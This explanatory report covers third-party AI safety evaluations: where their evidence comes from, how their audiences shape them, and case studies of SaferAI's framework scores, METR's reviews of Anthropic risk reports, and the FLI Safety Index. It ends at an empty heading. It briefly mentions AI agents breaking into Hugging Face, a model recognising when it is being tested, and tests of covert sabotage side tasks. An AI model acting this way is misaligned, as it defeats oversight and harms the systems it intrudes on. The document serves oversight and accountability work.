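# Third-party AI safety evaluation reports: where their evidence comes from and how their readers shape them

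## What these reports are, who writes them and who reads them

In a third-party AI safety evaluation report, an evaluator from outside the company that built an AI system (the developer) assesses how dangerous the system is or how well the developer manages the danger. Most of these reports concern a small number of developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and a few dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, and AI systems that do things nobody asked them to do. Some evaluators examine a single model, while others examine the developer's conduct, such as whether it follows its safety framework. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities will trigger which safeguards. Safeguards are measures, such as refusals and filters, that limit what a model will do for its users.

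Two evaluators can publish very different reports on the same model without either making a mistake. Much of the difference comes from where they got their evidence and whom they wrote for.

"Evaluation" covers several activities, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) sorts for policymakers by the question the evaluator asks. Some evaluations test whether a model is capable of something, such as giving correct protocols for certain virology experiments. Others test whether the model is useful to somebody, which a capable model may not be if the same information is a short web search away. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with graded answers, address capability. Uplift studies address usefulness by comparing people who attempt a task with the model and people who attempt it without. In red-teaming, testers try to get a model past its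 own restrictions.

These measurements of danger are indirect, since nobody carries out a biological attack to see whether the model helps. CSET calls them proxies. Someone therefore has to argue from the proxy results to a conclusion about the danger, and in a third-party report an outsider makes that argument and takes responsibility for it.

### Three documents that look similar

A benchmark table lists scores, usually so that readers can compare models, and includes no such argument. CSET points out that a score can rise because the developer optimised the model for the test or because the test questions were in the training data, and readers can't tell from a table whether either happened.

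A system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards, contains an argument, but the developer makes that argument and decides what goes in. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that details of how the developer reached its results can be scant. System cards often include outside findings too, which makes it harder to separate an evaluator's report from the developer's case. A practical check is to ask who had final say over the text. If the developer picked a paragraph from an evaluator's findings, that paragraph is part of the developer's case.

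The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, draws a similar distinction. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lists three jobs for outsiders: checking whether the developer's evaluations support its conclusions, testing the same claims by different methods, and providing expertise or extra people for assessments that the developer cannot staff itself. The Forum treats the third job as less related to evaluating safety claims. Someone who does only that job is closer to a contractor than to a third-party evaluator.

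Financial auditors check a company's accounts against established rules, and other rules determine who may be an auditor and which ties to the client disqualify them. AI evaluation has very few such rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that without set standards for competence and independence, two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of vastly different rigour. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in this argument, but evaluators also told NPR that no standards govern how they work with developers or what goes into a report. Several evaluators have adopted a voluntary standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions and includes questions about conflicts of interest, but its force is limited. Under AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days; SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological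 capabilities, agreed on five with OpenAI for the Astra model and got four. SecureBio narrowed the evaluation's scope and disclosed the number of days.

Anthropic prefers a comparison with bank supervision. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), points in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees on behalf of a regulator. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic concedes that the parallel is imperfect. One imperfection is that a regulator sends the supervisor to the bank, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

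### Who writes them

The field is small, a few dozen organisations worldwide by the estimate of Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom and spoke to NPR.

Nonprofit evaluators have written many of the best-known reports. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian nonprofit, tests how well models handle long tasks on their own and reviews developers' claims about risk. It lists 22 reports and reviews going back to March 2023 and labels each one "Partnership" or "No company involvement". Only three are labelled "No company involvement", and they all concern models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download. METR has assessed the leading American models with their developers' cooperation, though it takes no payment for the work.

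The clearest example of a government evaluator is the UK AI Security Institute. In September 2025 it examined Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, as did Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in AI systems that deceive their developers. Both found, as Anthropic's own staff had, that the model was much better than its predecessors at noticing that it was being tested, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. The American government has also asked for access to models before release, which would make it both an evaluator and a reader. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the order asks for a month of access to advanced models, down from 90 days in an earlier draft.

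Advocacy groups grade companies rather than models. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts give each developer letter grades for its safety practices.

Commercial firms are the latest evaluators to start working inside AI companies. In September 2026, Anthropic engaged the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate and red-team its models from within. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which Anthropic is funding directly for now, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

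### Autumn 2026

These reports became more important in the autumn of 2026, when developers began promising evaluators access from inside their companies. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, giving the incident as one of his two reasons. He also committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company with access much like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. On 29 September the White House released an Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia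 and SpaceXAI. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and have a board committee oversee all of this. The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that it establishes no common auditor and specifies no single testing method. By mid-October six METR employees had office space and company hardware at Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. In November OpenAI began a pilot for four evaluators, which looked much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The same month, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation covering testing, auditing and embedded evaluators in *We Must Pace the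 Frontier, Part 2*. Until a government passes such a law, much of this access depends on promises that developers can withdraw.

### Four sources

Developer documents are the easiest source to get. They include system cards, safety frameworks and risk reports, in which a developer makes its case for how much risk its models pose. An evaluator can check whether the argument is coherent and whether the cited evidence supports it, but it is much harder to tell from the documents what the developer left out.

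A panel of experts judges matters that nobody knows how to measure, such as whether a company's emergency plan is adequate. The panel's opinion can only be as well informed as the material available to it.

Inspector access is permission to examine non-public records, systems or staff inside the company. It lets an outsider compare what a developer wrote with what it did. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months, examining training, evaluations and the company's internal use of its models. The weakness is that the company decides what outsiders can examine.

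An independent test is one the evaluator designs or runs on the model. Its evidence does not come through the developer, but it may not apply far beyond the test's conditions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure results are informative outside those conditions.

Many reports mix these sources. A reader deciding how far to trust a particular claim has to find out which source it came from, because a report that is well founded overall can still include a claim supported only by the developer's word.

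### Four readers, and what they change

The evaluated company decides whether to release the model, fix it first or hold it back. Researchers decide whether the result is sound enough to build on. Policy staff in governments and regulators decide whether it calls for a new rule, an inquiry or no action. Journalists decide whether to cover it, and members of the public decide how worried to be and whether to use the product.

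The company may get a private report, while everyone else reads the public one. Sometimes the public report is redacted, meaning that information is removed before publication, usually at the company's request. Evaluators know whom they are writing for, and occasionally someone says so explicitly. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire, one of the four evaluators in OpenAI's pilot, will analyse models during training, and that the "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire will also publish its findings, but a finding that helps an engineer debug a training run has to be written differently from one that helps a legislator.

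An evaluator with a particular reader in mind may change the assumptions (which threat, which attacker, safeguards on or off), the emphasis (which finding comes first) and the level of detail.

Here is an invented result. An evaluator sets a fictional model against 40 simulated office networks. With the safeguards switched off, the model takes control of 12. With the safeguards on, as customers would have it, the model takes control of 2, and both times the same filter failed to react. The evaluator might write, in sentences as invented as the result:

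- To the developer: "One filter failed in both of the successful attacks against the protected model; the logs are attached, and we recommend a repair and a retest before release."
- To researchers: "Without safeguards the model took control of 12 of 40 networks (30%, 95% confidence interval 18% to 45%), with one attempt per network."
- To policy staff: "The model can take over a small office network by itself, and the only barrier between that ability and the public is a set of filters that the developer may loosen without telling anyone."
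- To journalists and the public: "In a laboratory test, the version of the model that customers can use broke into 2 of 40 practice networks."

All four are accurate accounts of the same 80 runs. A newspaper reader sees 5% and a researcher sees 30%, entirely because of different assumptions. The 30% is the relevant figure if someone might steal a copy of the model or get around its filters, while the 5% describes a customer with an ordinary account. Evaluators also make assumptions about the attacker's skill, which can matter more than the model. CSET cites a January 2024 RAND study on planning biological attacks, in which differences in participants' expertise were more likely to affect their success than access to a language model was. Models have improved enormously since, so the finding is weak evidence about today's risk. But evaluators still have to choose between testing with novices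 and testing with experts, and a regulator worried about amateurs needs a different test from one worried about hostile states.

Each version of a report emphasizes what its readers need for their decisions. The developer's version starts with the filter, because an engineer can repair it this week. The model's underlying ability matters more to policy staff, because it will remain after the repair.

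The public version leaves out detail. Two successes in 40 is a small count, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to about 16%. A reader who takes "2 of 40" to mean "safe 95% of the time" is concluding more than the evaluator knows. The developer's version includes logs that show exactly where the filter fails, which is a good reason not to publish them.

Of the three kinds of change, a missing assumption is the hardest for a reader to undo. A reader who wants more detail can look for a longer version, and one who suspects the emphasis is misleading can read past the first page. But if the last sentence left out the words "the version of the model that customers can use", the number would still appear to measure what the model can do, and it would be wrong by a factor of six.

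## Working from the developer's own documents

An evaluator with no access to a developer's models, staff or records can still work from the documents the developer publishes, and readers can check the findings against the same documents. These documents show what the developer has promised to do, but seldom whether it has done it.

### The procedure

The evaluator starts by collecting system cards, risk reports and safety frameworks, and has to keep track of which is which. "We test for this ability" is a promise when it appears in a safety framework, but in a system card it describes a test the developer ran once, on one model. Risk reports have the widest scope. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers all of the company's models, including those it runs only internally, and discusses its safeguards and security as well as the models' abilities.

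The next step is to set a cut-off date, because developers edit these documents after publishing them. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists edits on 6 and 10 February. Most are trivial, such as a benchmark score changing from 70.7% to 70.6%. But on 10 February Anthropic also changed a commitment about "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5 into one about "all future frontier models". Anthropic says it did this to match the wording of an earlier card, and that may be the only reason. The change still narrowed the commitment, and an evaluator's quotation from 9 February would have been out of date the next day.

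Developers revise their documents, so the evaluator saves a dated copy of everything. When Anthropic revised its report on sabotage (the risk that a model tampers with the systems or decisions of the organisation using it), METR (2026) published separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions, with an appendix on the differences. A cut-off date also has a drawback, since it leaves out recent events. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers events only up to 15 July, and in a commentary titled *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) remarks that a month now seems like quite a while.

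The evaluator then breaks the text into separate claims. Suppose a developer writes that its model can't replace a junior researcher, so the risk from automated research is very low. That sentence contains a claim about ability and a claim about risk. It also depends on an unstated assumption that a model must be able to replace a researcher before it can do this kind of harm. Each of the three needs different evidence, and the unstated assumption is the easiest to overlook.

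The evaluator then asks the developer about the gaps. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions about the sabotage report, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes how some of the answers changed its assessment. Two of them revealed facts that were not in Anthropic's report. One was that Anthropic's scan for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. Anthropic had done a basic human review of those instead, which largely settled the matter. The other answer concerned a test of whether the model could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic said that the test had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower than the published figure. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to expect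 uncaught errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

Finally, the evaluator marks each claim as "checked", "unchecked" or "uncheckable". A claim is checked if the evaluator has compared it with some evidence beyond the developer's own statement, though it can still turn out to be false. It is unchecked if such evidence exists but the evaluator hasn't examined it, and uncheckable if no document could settle the matter.

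### Scoring safety frameworks

The largest exercise of this kind comes from SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. For each of the 780 scores, they published the relevant quotations, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement.

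One third-party evaluation used only the developers' frameworks and excluded system cards and research papers. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended red-teaming in a 2022 paper, but if the practice isn't in its current framework, an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic still does it. Big companies also publish more, so counting every document would favour them.

The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total:

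- identifying risks;
- analysing them, which includes deciding how much risk is acceptable;
- treating them with safeguards and monitoring;
- governance, meaning who decides and who checks.

Every criterion has a checklist. To score well on risk tolerance, for instance, a company has to state the most risk it will accept in each area, perhaps as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. The scorers can give 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. They give 10% for only acknowledging the subject, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 90% for comprehensive detail. They score tentative wording such as "we may consider" lower than a commitment such as "we will".

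Anthropic's score for transparency about evaluation results is a weighted average of two parts. Sharing results with the relevant people counts for 85%, and Anthropic scores 90 on it. Letting external evaluators write their reports without interference counts for the other 15%, and Anthropic scores 0 on it.

0.85 × 90 + 0.15 × 0 = 76.5

Stelling and colleagues report Anthropic's 76.5% on this criterion as 77%. The criterion makes up 10% of the monitoring score, monitoring makes up half of the risk treatment score, and risk treatment makes up a quarter of the total. The criterion therefore adds 76.5 × 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.25, or slightly less than one percentage point, to Anthropic's overall score.

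None of the twelve companies makes any commitment not to interfere with external evaluators. If Anthropic made a perfect one, its overall score would rise by less than a fifth of a point. Someone who relies on third-party reports might think such a commitment matters far more than its weight implies. The researchers say the weights are their own assessment of importance, and they published all the weights and scores, so a reader who disagrees can recalculate the total.

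In the 2026 revision of the study, Anthropic scores highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median is 18%, and Cohere is last with 8%. These scores are low, but the researchers deliberately chose an aspirational standard, and AI companies have had far less time than airlines to develop such practices. A more useful number is probably 54%, the score of a hypothetical company that adopted the best provision any of the twelve has written for each criterion, because it is based on provisions that companies have already shown they can write.

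The scores also depend on judgement. One researcher first scored three of the groups and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed everything, and they revised the scores until few disagreements remained. Agreement after discussion is weaker evidence than two people reaching the same score separately. The researchers also disclose a conflict of interest, since SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third.

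The choice of documents can change the ranking. Stelling and colleagues, who score the companies' frameworks, give Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that looks at company practices more broadly, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The AI Safety Index, which also draws on more than frameworks, puts Google DeepMind ahead as well. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta makes more explicit commitments in its framework, while Google DeepMind relies more on phrases like "if deemed necessary". Meta's lead therefore reflects a difference between the two frameworks and doesn't show that Meta is the safer developer. The cut-off date also matters, because Anthropic's 34% is for the May 2025 version of its framework, which it replaced in February 2026.

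### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

A study that scores safety frameworks compares what many companies promise. METR's review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report examines a single argument in depth, with help from the developer.

The section is five pages long and concerns automated R&D. Anthropic worries that AI systems able to do research by themselves could speed up technology so much that they upset the balance of power between countries, or that humans lose control of the AI. Anthropic argues that this risk is very low because Claude Opus 4.6 is not close to being able to fully automate such work.

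Anthropic's own tests had become poor evidence that the model was not equivalent to an entry-level researcher. The model scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal research set. On another set it scored 0.613, and Anthropic needed a score below 0.6 to rule out equivalence. The argument therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether, within three months and with improvements to the software and tools around it, the model could more likely than not become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. According to the risk report, none of them thought it met this threshold.

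METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists what Anthropic supplied. A non-public supplement contained an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring whether AI research was speeding up, the survey questions, and details of how Anthropic followed up with the survey's participants. METR also drew on material from its sabotage review, including the answers to two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic redacted from the public version of the sabotage report. METR began work on 6 March 2026 and sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and the finished review on 27 April.

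The correspondence revealed a mistake in the survey result. Anthropic had already disclosed in the system card that five of the 16 participants at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted the five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of them had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as "unlikely". The correct result was 15 answers of "unlikely" and one missing.

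One answer out of 16 doesn't change much, but METR's other objections to the survey were more damaging. The lowest option was "<50% chance", so participants who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have given the same answer. Fifteen answers of "<50% chance" can't show that the probability is very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people write in a number.

Anthropic also told staff at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs for "ruling out" a higher risk level, and followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw no reason to think that the follow-ups had strongly pressured anyone, although it received only summaries of them. It also doubted that people accurately judge AI's effect on their own work, given its experience running controlled trials on software developers.

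Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because Anthropic had ruled out full automation of research without showing that partial automation was safe. An AI system that ran all the experiments while humans chose the research direction could still speed up AI progress enormously.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of its own tests of the model and because people had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR writes that it would likely have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It had reached its verdict on sabotage in a similar way, saying that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

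This kind of outside evidence isn't available before a release, when a developer has to decide whether to go ahead. If METR had done the same review in early February, without that evidence, it would likely have had to demand much more information. METR says it might also have rated some of the problems "critical", its term for a flaw serious enough to make it reject the key conclusion.

For each major claim, METR rates the reasoning and the adequacy of the information, and separately says whether it agrees. It gave Anthropic's main claim "significant issues" for reasoning and "agree" for the conclusion. Readers could get opposite impressions from two accurate news stories that each reported only one of these ratings.

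Some claims from the same section, sorted by the three marks described earlier, look like this:

| Anthropic's claim | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None of the 16 staff thought the model met the threshold | Checked, and wrong by one answer | METR obtained the questions and details of the follow-up |
| The model scored 0.613 on an internal set of research tasks | Unchecked | METR reports no rerun of the tests |
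| AI research can serve as an early indicator for other fields | Unchecked | METR thought this likely but lacked the expertise to investigate it deeply |
| Staff revised their answers because they had misread the threshold or thought again | Uncheckable from documents | METR had only Anthropic's summaries, so someone would have to ask the staff |
| Anthropic will write fuller reports if it becomes less confident | Uncheckable for now | It is a promise about the future |

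METR delivered two versions of the review on the same day. One assesses Anthropic's report as it stood, and the other assumes that Anthropic will make certain corrections. In the original version's summary, METR reports "a significant issue with the presentation of the evidence", meaning the miscounted answer. In the updated summary, METR reports no issues with the presentation, and only a footnote explains that this depends on the expected correction. METR recommends the original, and a reader who opened the updated version instead could easily miss the problem.

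Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, but it didn't, and it redacted nothing. It had allowed METR to say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so a veto would at least have prompted questions about the missing review. In future, METR wants developers to be able to redact material but not veto publication.

### What documents cannot show

A company may not follow its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released its model Grok 4 without a model card. Outsiders could see that the card was missing, but most commitments concern things that happen inside the company, such as who may see a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or who can stop a release. A score based on a company's documents will also be too low if the company does more than it writes down.

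Omissions are even harder to assess, though redactions are easier than other omissions because the developer marks them. METR examined all five redactions in the sabotage report and concluded that publishing those passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It thought that some of the information in one passage could have been published with little downside. Anthropic also left out, without marking the omission, that 4% of the scan had failed. METR found out because it asked, and it didn't assess whether Anthropic should have published the information it gave only in correspondence.

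Sometimes the developer is also unaware of a problem. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers (the filters that screen what a model is asked and what it answers) that it hadn't noticed earlier. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the discovery led the company to retrospectively raise its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Careful reading of the company's documents during those months would not have revealed the gap, because the people writing them didn't know about it.

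### Does this reward good writing?

Document review measures, to a large extent, how well a company writes. Amazon gets the best score for protecting its models from theft, 74%, with nearly three pages of security detail that names particular encryption standards. xAI, which says only that it has "appropriate" standards, gets 0%. Amazon may well have better security, but the study can't show that. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they can assess whether a framework describes a process, but not whether the process is any good. A company could hire a skilled policy writer and raise its score without changing anything else. Standards for what a model report should disclose would make documents easier to compare, but they wouldn't remove this problem.

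The usual reply is that critics can use a company's public commitments against it. The criticism of xAI over Grok 4 has force because xAI had made its promise in writing. California's SB 53 adds a penalty of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework. That is very little money for such a company, and Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

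Another problem with the reply is that companies have a reason to make vague promises if they are penalized for breaking specific ones. The rubric discourages this by giving low scores to discretionary language, but a company's lawyers may worry less about a poor score from a nonprofit than about a fine. Companies can also withdraw a commitment before anyone holds them to it. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyberattack ability, and the final framework, published that August, no longer contained them. Anyone who had kept the draft could see the change, which is another reason to save dated copies, but there was no longer a commitment to enforce.

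So the reply works for promises that are specific, still in force, and about something outsiders can see. Many promises don't meet the last condition. For example, Anthropic scores 100% for stating how often it will re-evaluate its models, but an outsider would need its internal records to check whether it does.

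## Using a panel of experts

Even if a developer published every document it has, some questions would stay open, such as whether it could keep control of an AI system more capable than any human. Nobody has built such a system, so an evaluator can't test the developer's plan, and reading the plan more closely only clarifies what the developer intends. The evaluator can still ask people who have spent years on the problem whether they find the plan convincing, and publish their answers as expert judgement.

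Panels can also weigh things that have no common unit. Suppose a company tests its models thoroughly but punishes employees who complain. SaferAI handled such trade-offs by setting weights in advance and applying the same formula to every company. A panel can instead decide case by case how much the punishment matters. This works better for unusual cases, but makes it harder for outsiders to work out why a company got its grade.

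There is no neutral way to choose a panel. Many specialists in AI safety entered the field because they thought AI was dangerous, so choosing panelists for their expertise tends to select people who are already worried about AI. Choosing people who build AI brings in financial interests.

The organiser also decides what the members read. Giving everyone the same file makes their grades comparable, though a mistake in the file then reaches every member.

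Panel members who confer can correct each other's factual errors, but they may also defer to whoever is most famous. Their disagreements are more informative if they don't confer, because nobody has talked anyone out of a view. Someone then has to combine the views by taking an average or a median, or by negotiating a joint text. The International AI Safety Report, which is written for governments, uses a negotiated text.

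### The AI Safety Index of summer 2026

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies. The Institute's staff first gathered evidence under 37 indicators in six domains:

- risk assessment (6 indicators), which covers the tests a company has actually run on its current models;
- current harms (9), including benchmark scores, safety incidents and military use;
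- safety frameworks (4), for which the Institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators but not its scores;
- existential safety (4), meaning preparation for future systems that match or exceed human abilities;
- governance and accountability (4), mostly about whistleblowing;
- information sharing (10), which includes a company's stance on regulation.

Most of the evidence was public: system cards, research papers, policies, interviews, news reports and other organisations' benchmarks. The Institute also emailed the companies a survey on 20 April 2026. Its 34 questions, including 16 about whistleblowing, covered matters the companies seldom disclose. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai completed it, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. The evidence runs to 3 June, when the reviewers received it in 85 pages of grading sheets.

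To guide reviewers, those sheets summarize the relevant Chinese rules for each domain. A reviewer used to American companies might otherwise take a lack of voluntary pledges for a lack of effort, when the Chinese government may already require the same thing by law. The sheets also contain at least one odd number, a score of 0.00 for Google's Gemini model on a test of social bias where most of the others score above 0.6. Gemini's average over five safety tests, 0.87, is correct only if that zero is left out. The zero may well come from a failed test run, but the reviewers had to notice this for themselves.

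Reviewers graded only the domains they had expertise in, using letters from A+ to F. For risk assessment, an A requires state-of-the-art evaluations with independent review and "no serious harm potential". A C means partial assessments with serious harms "mostly controlled", and an F means no credible assessment and uncontrolled harm. The scale combines the quality of the testing and the danger of the model in a single grade. A company that tests very well and finds that its model is dangerous deserves an A for the testing but a much lower grade for the danger, so two careful reviewers could grade it differently.

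The Institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain. It converts letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F, averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, and then averages the six domain scores. Existential safety, which has four indicators, therefore counts as much as information sharing, which has ten.

The summer edition gives only letters for the domains, so nobody outside the Institute can repeat the last step. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, also gives the numbers. For Anthropic they were:

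(3.18 + 2.43 + 2.65 + 1.22 + 2.82 + 3.74) ÷ 6 = 2.67

These are the summer results, with the winter scores for comparison:

| Company | Summer 2026 | Winter 2025 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 2.67 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 2.31 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
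| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | 2.08 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | 1.10 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | 1.12 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | 0.98 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | 1.17 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | 1.02 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | not graded | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

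Some grades are easier to understand with the reviewers' comments. In existential safety, the reviewers found that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy". According to the Future of Life Institute, these three scored above the rest only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. Anthropic's D+ in this category mostly reflects its publications, but a reader who sees only the grade could easily assume that the company has a poor plan.

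The panel's grades can also be compared with SaferAI's rubric scores, since both drew on much of the same evidence about safety frameworks. SaferAI scored Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, while the panel gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-, though newer documents may explain part of this reversal. The scores differ much more than the rankings. Anthropic received a B- from the panel and 34% from SaferAI, mainly because the two had different ideas of what full marks would require.

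### How exact is a 2.28?

OpenAI's score fell by 0.03 between the two editions, to just below 2.3, the boundary for a C+. The Institute's summary table marks the change with a downward arrow. Google DeepMind's score fell more, by 0.07, but has no arrow because it stayed within the range for a C. The Institute seems to have applied the C+ boundary inconsistently, since its results chapter still gives OpenAI a C+.

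One reviewer can cause differences this small. If all seven reviewers grade a domain and one of them raises a company's grade by a full letter, from C to B, the domain score rises by one seventh of a point and the overall score by one sixth of that, about 0.02. If only three reviewers grade the domain, the overall score rises by about 0.06, enough to lift Anthropic from a C+ to a B-. The winter edition required at least three grades per domain, but the summer edition mentions no minimum.

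Averages can also conceal how far the reviewers agree. Here are three invented panels, each grading the same fictional company:

| Panel | Seven grades | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| In agreement | C+, C, C, C, C, C, C- | 2.0 (C) | C |
| Split | A-, A-, B+, D+, D, D, F | 2.0 (C) | D+ |
| One dissenter | B-, B-, C+, C+, C, C, F | 2.0 (C) | C+ |

All three panels give the company a C, but a regulator should respond differently to each. The first panel thinks the company is mediocre. On the second, three members are impressed and four are alarmed, and none of them would give it a C. A split like this is quite likely if some members grade the quality of the testing and others grade the danger. Members of the third panel mostly think the company is slightly better than a C, but one gives it a lower grade because they have seen something, or misread something, that the others haven't.

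The Future of Life Institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, which presumably lets them be frank about companies they may have to deal with later. But it could publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain without revealing who gave them.

It could also separate changes in the companies from changes in the panel. Two of the eight winter reviewers, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman, were not on the summer panel, and Robert Trager joined. Anthropic's score for risk assessment fell from 3.18 to below 2.7. Perhaps Anthropic's testing got worse, or the reviewers came to expect more as models became more dangerous, or the two who left had scored more generously. Comparing only the scores of the six reviewers who served both times would do much to show which explanation is right.

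### Companies that don't answer

Five companies completed the survey in each edition, but xAI did so only in winter and Meta only in summer. From winter to summer, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

The survey probably explains only part of this. Meta also published a detailed safety report on its Muse Spark model, and reviewers noticed that the company had become more willing to discuss the risks after a change of leadership. xAI did badly on current harms, where reviewers cited reports that its Grok model had mass-produced sexual images of children. But the survey gave reviewers evidence about Meta that they couldn't have found elsewhere, including an unpublished whistleblower policy and further reporting rules that the company was still writing.

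Companies' survey answers matter most for the whistleblowing scores. The Future of Life Institute scored each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points, and gave 0 wherever it had no information. Google scores 5.6 based on its survey answers, close to the 5.7 for Anthropic, which publishes its policy. DeepSeek and Z.ai score 0.0, though Z.ai returned the survey with this section blank. xAI scores 1.0 based on its answers from the previous winter, which the Institute reused.

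A zero can therefore mean that a company has no such policy or that it hasn't described one. All nine companies score 0 for having clear rules on how long they keep investigation files. It seems more likely that some have such rules but haven't described them than that none has any. The Institute acknowledges that its reliance on public information makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. The reviewers handled this problem in different ways. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation.

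Evidence can be missing for reasons other than a company's failure to disclose it. Meta's Muse Spark had no results on any of the four outside benchmarks in the current harms domain, so the reviewers based Meta's D- in that domain on the other five indicators. The D- may be deserved, but it rests on much less evidence than OpenAI's C in the same domain.

One argument for treating silence harshly is that companies would otherwise have no reason to answer, but answering also carries a risk. OpenAI was the only company to explain how its outside testing related to its internal use of models, and it said the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The reviewers' recommendations for OpenAI now include assessing risks before broad internal use. Other companies may do the same or worse, but they received no such recommendation because they didn't disclose it. An evaluator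 could reduce this problem by marking an unanswered question "unknown" and showing the best and worst grades that the missing answer would allow.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Institute, takes it as a good sign that more than half the companies took part, after little or no interest at first. "It shows that they care", he says in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. That may be true over the life of the Index, but between the last two editions the share fell from five out of eight to five out of nine.

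### Who chose the reviewers?

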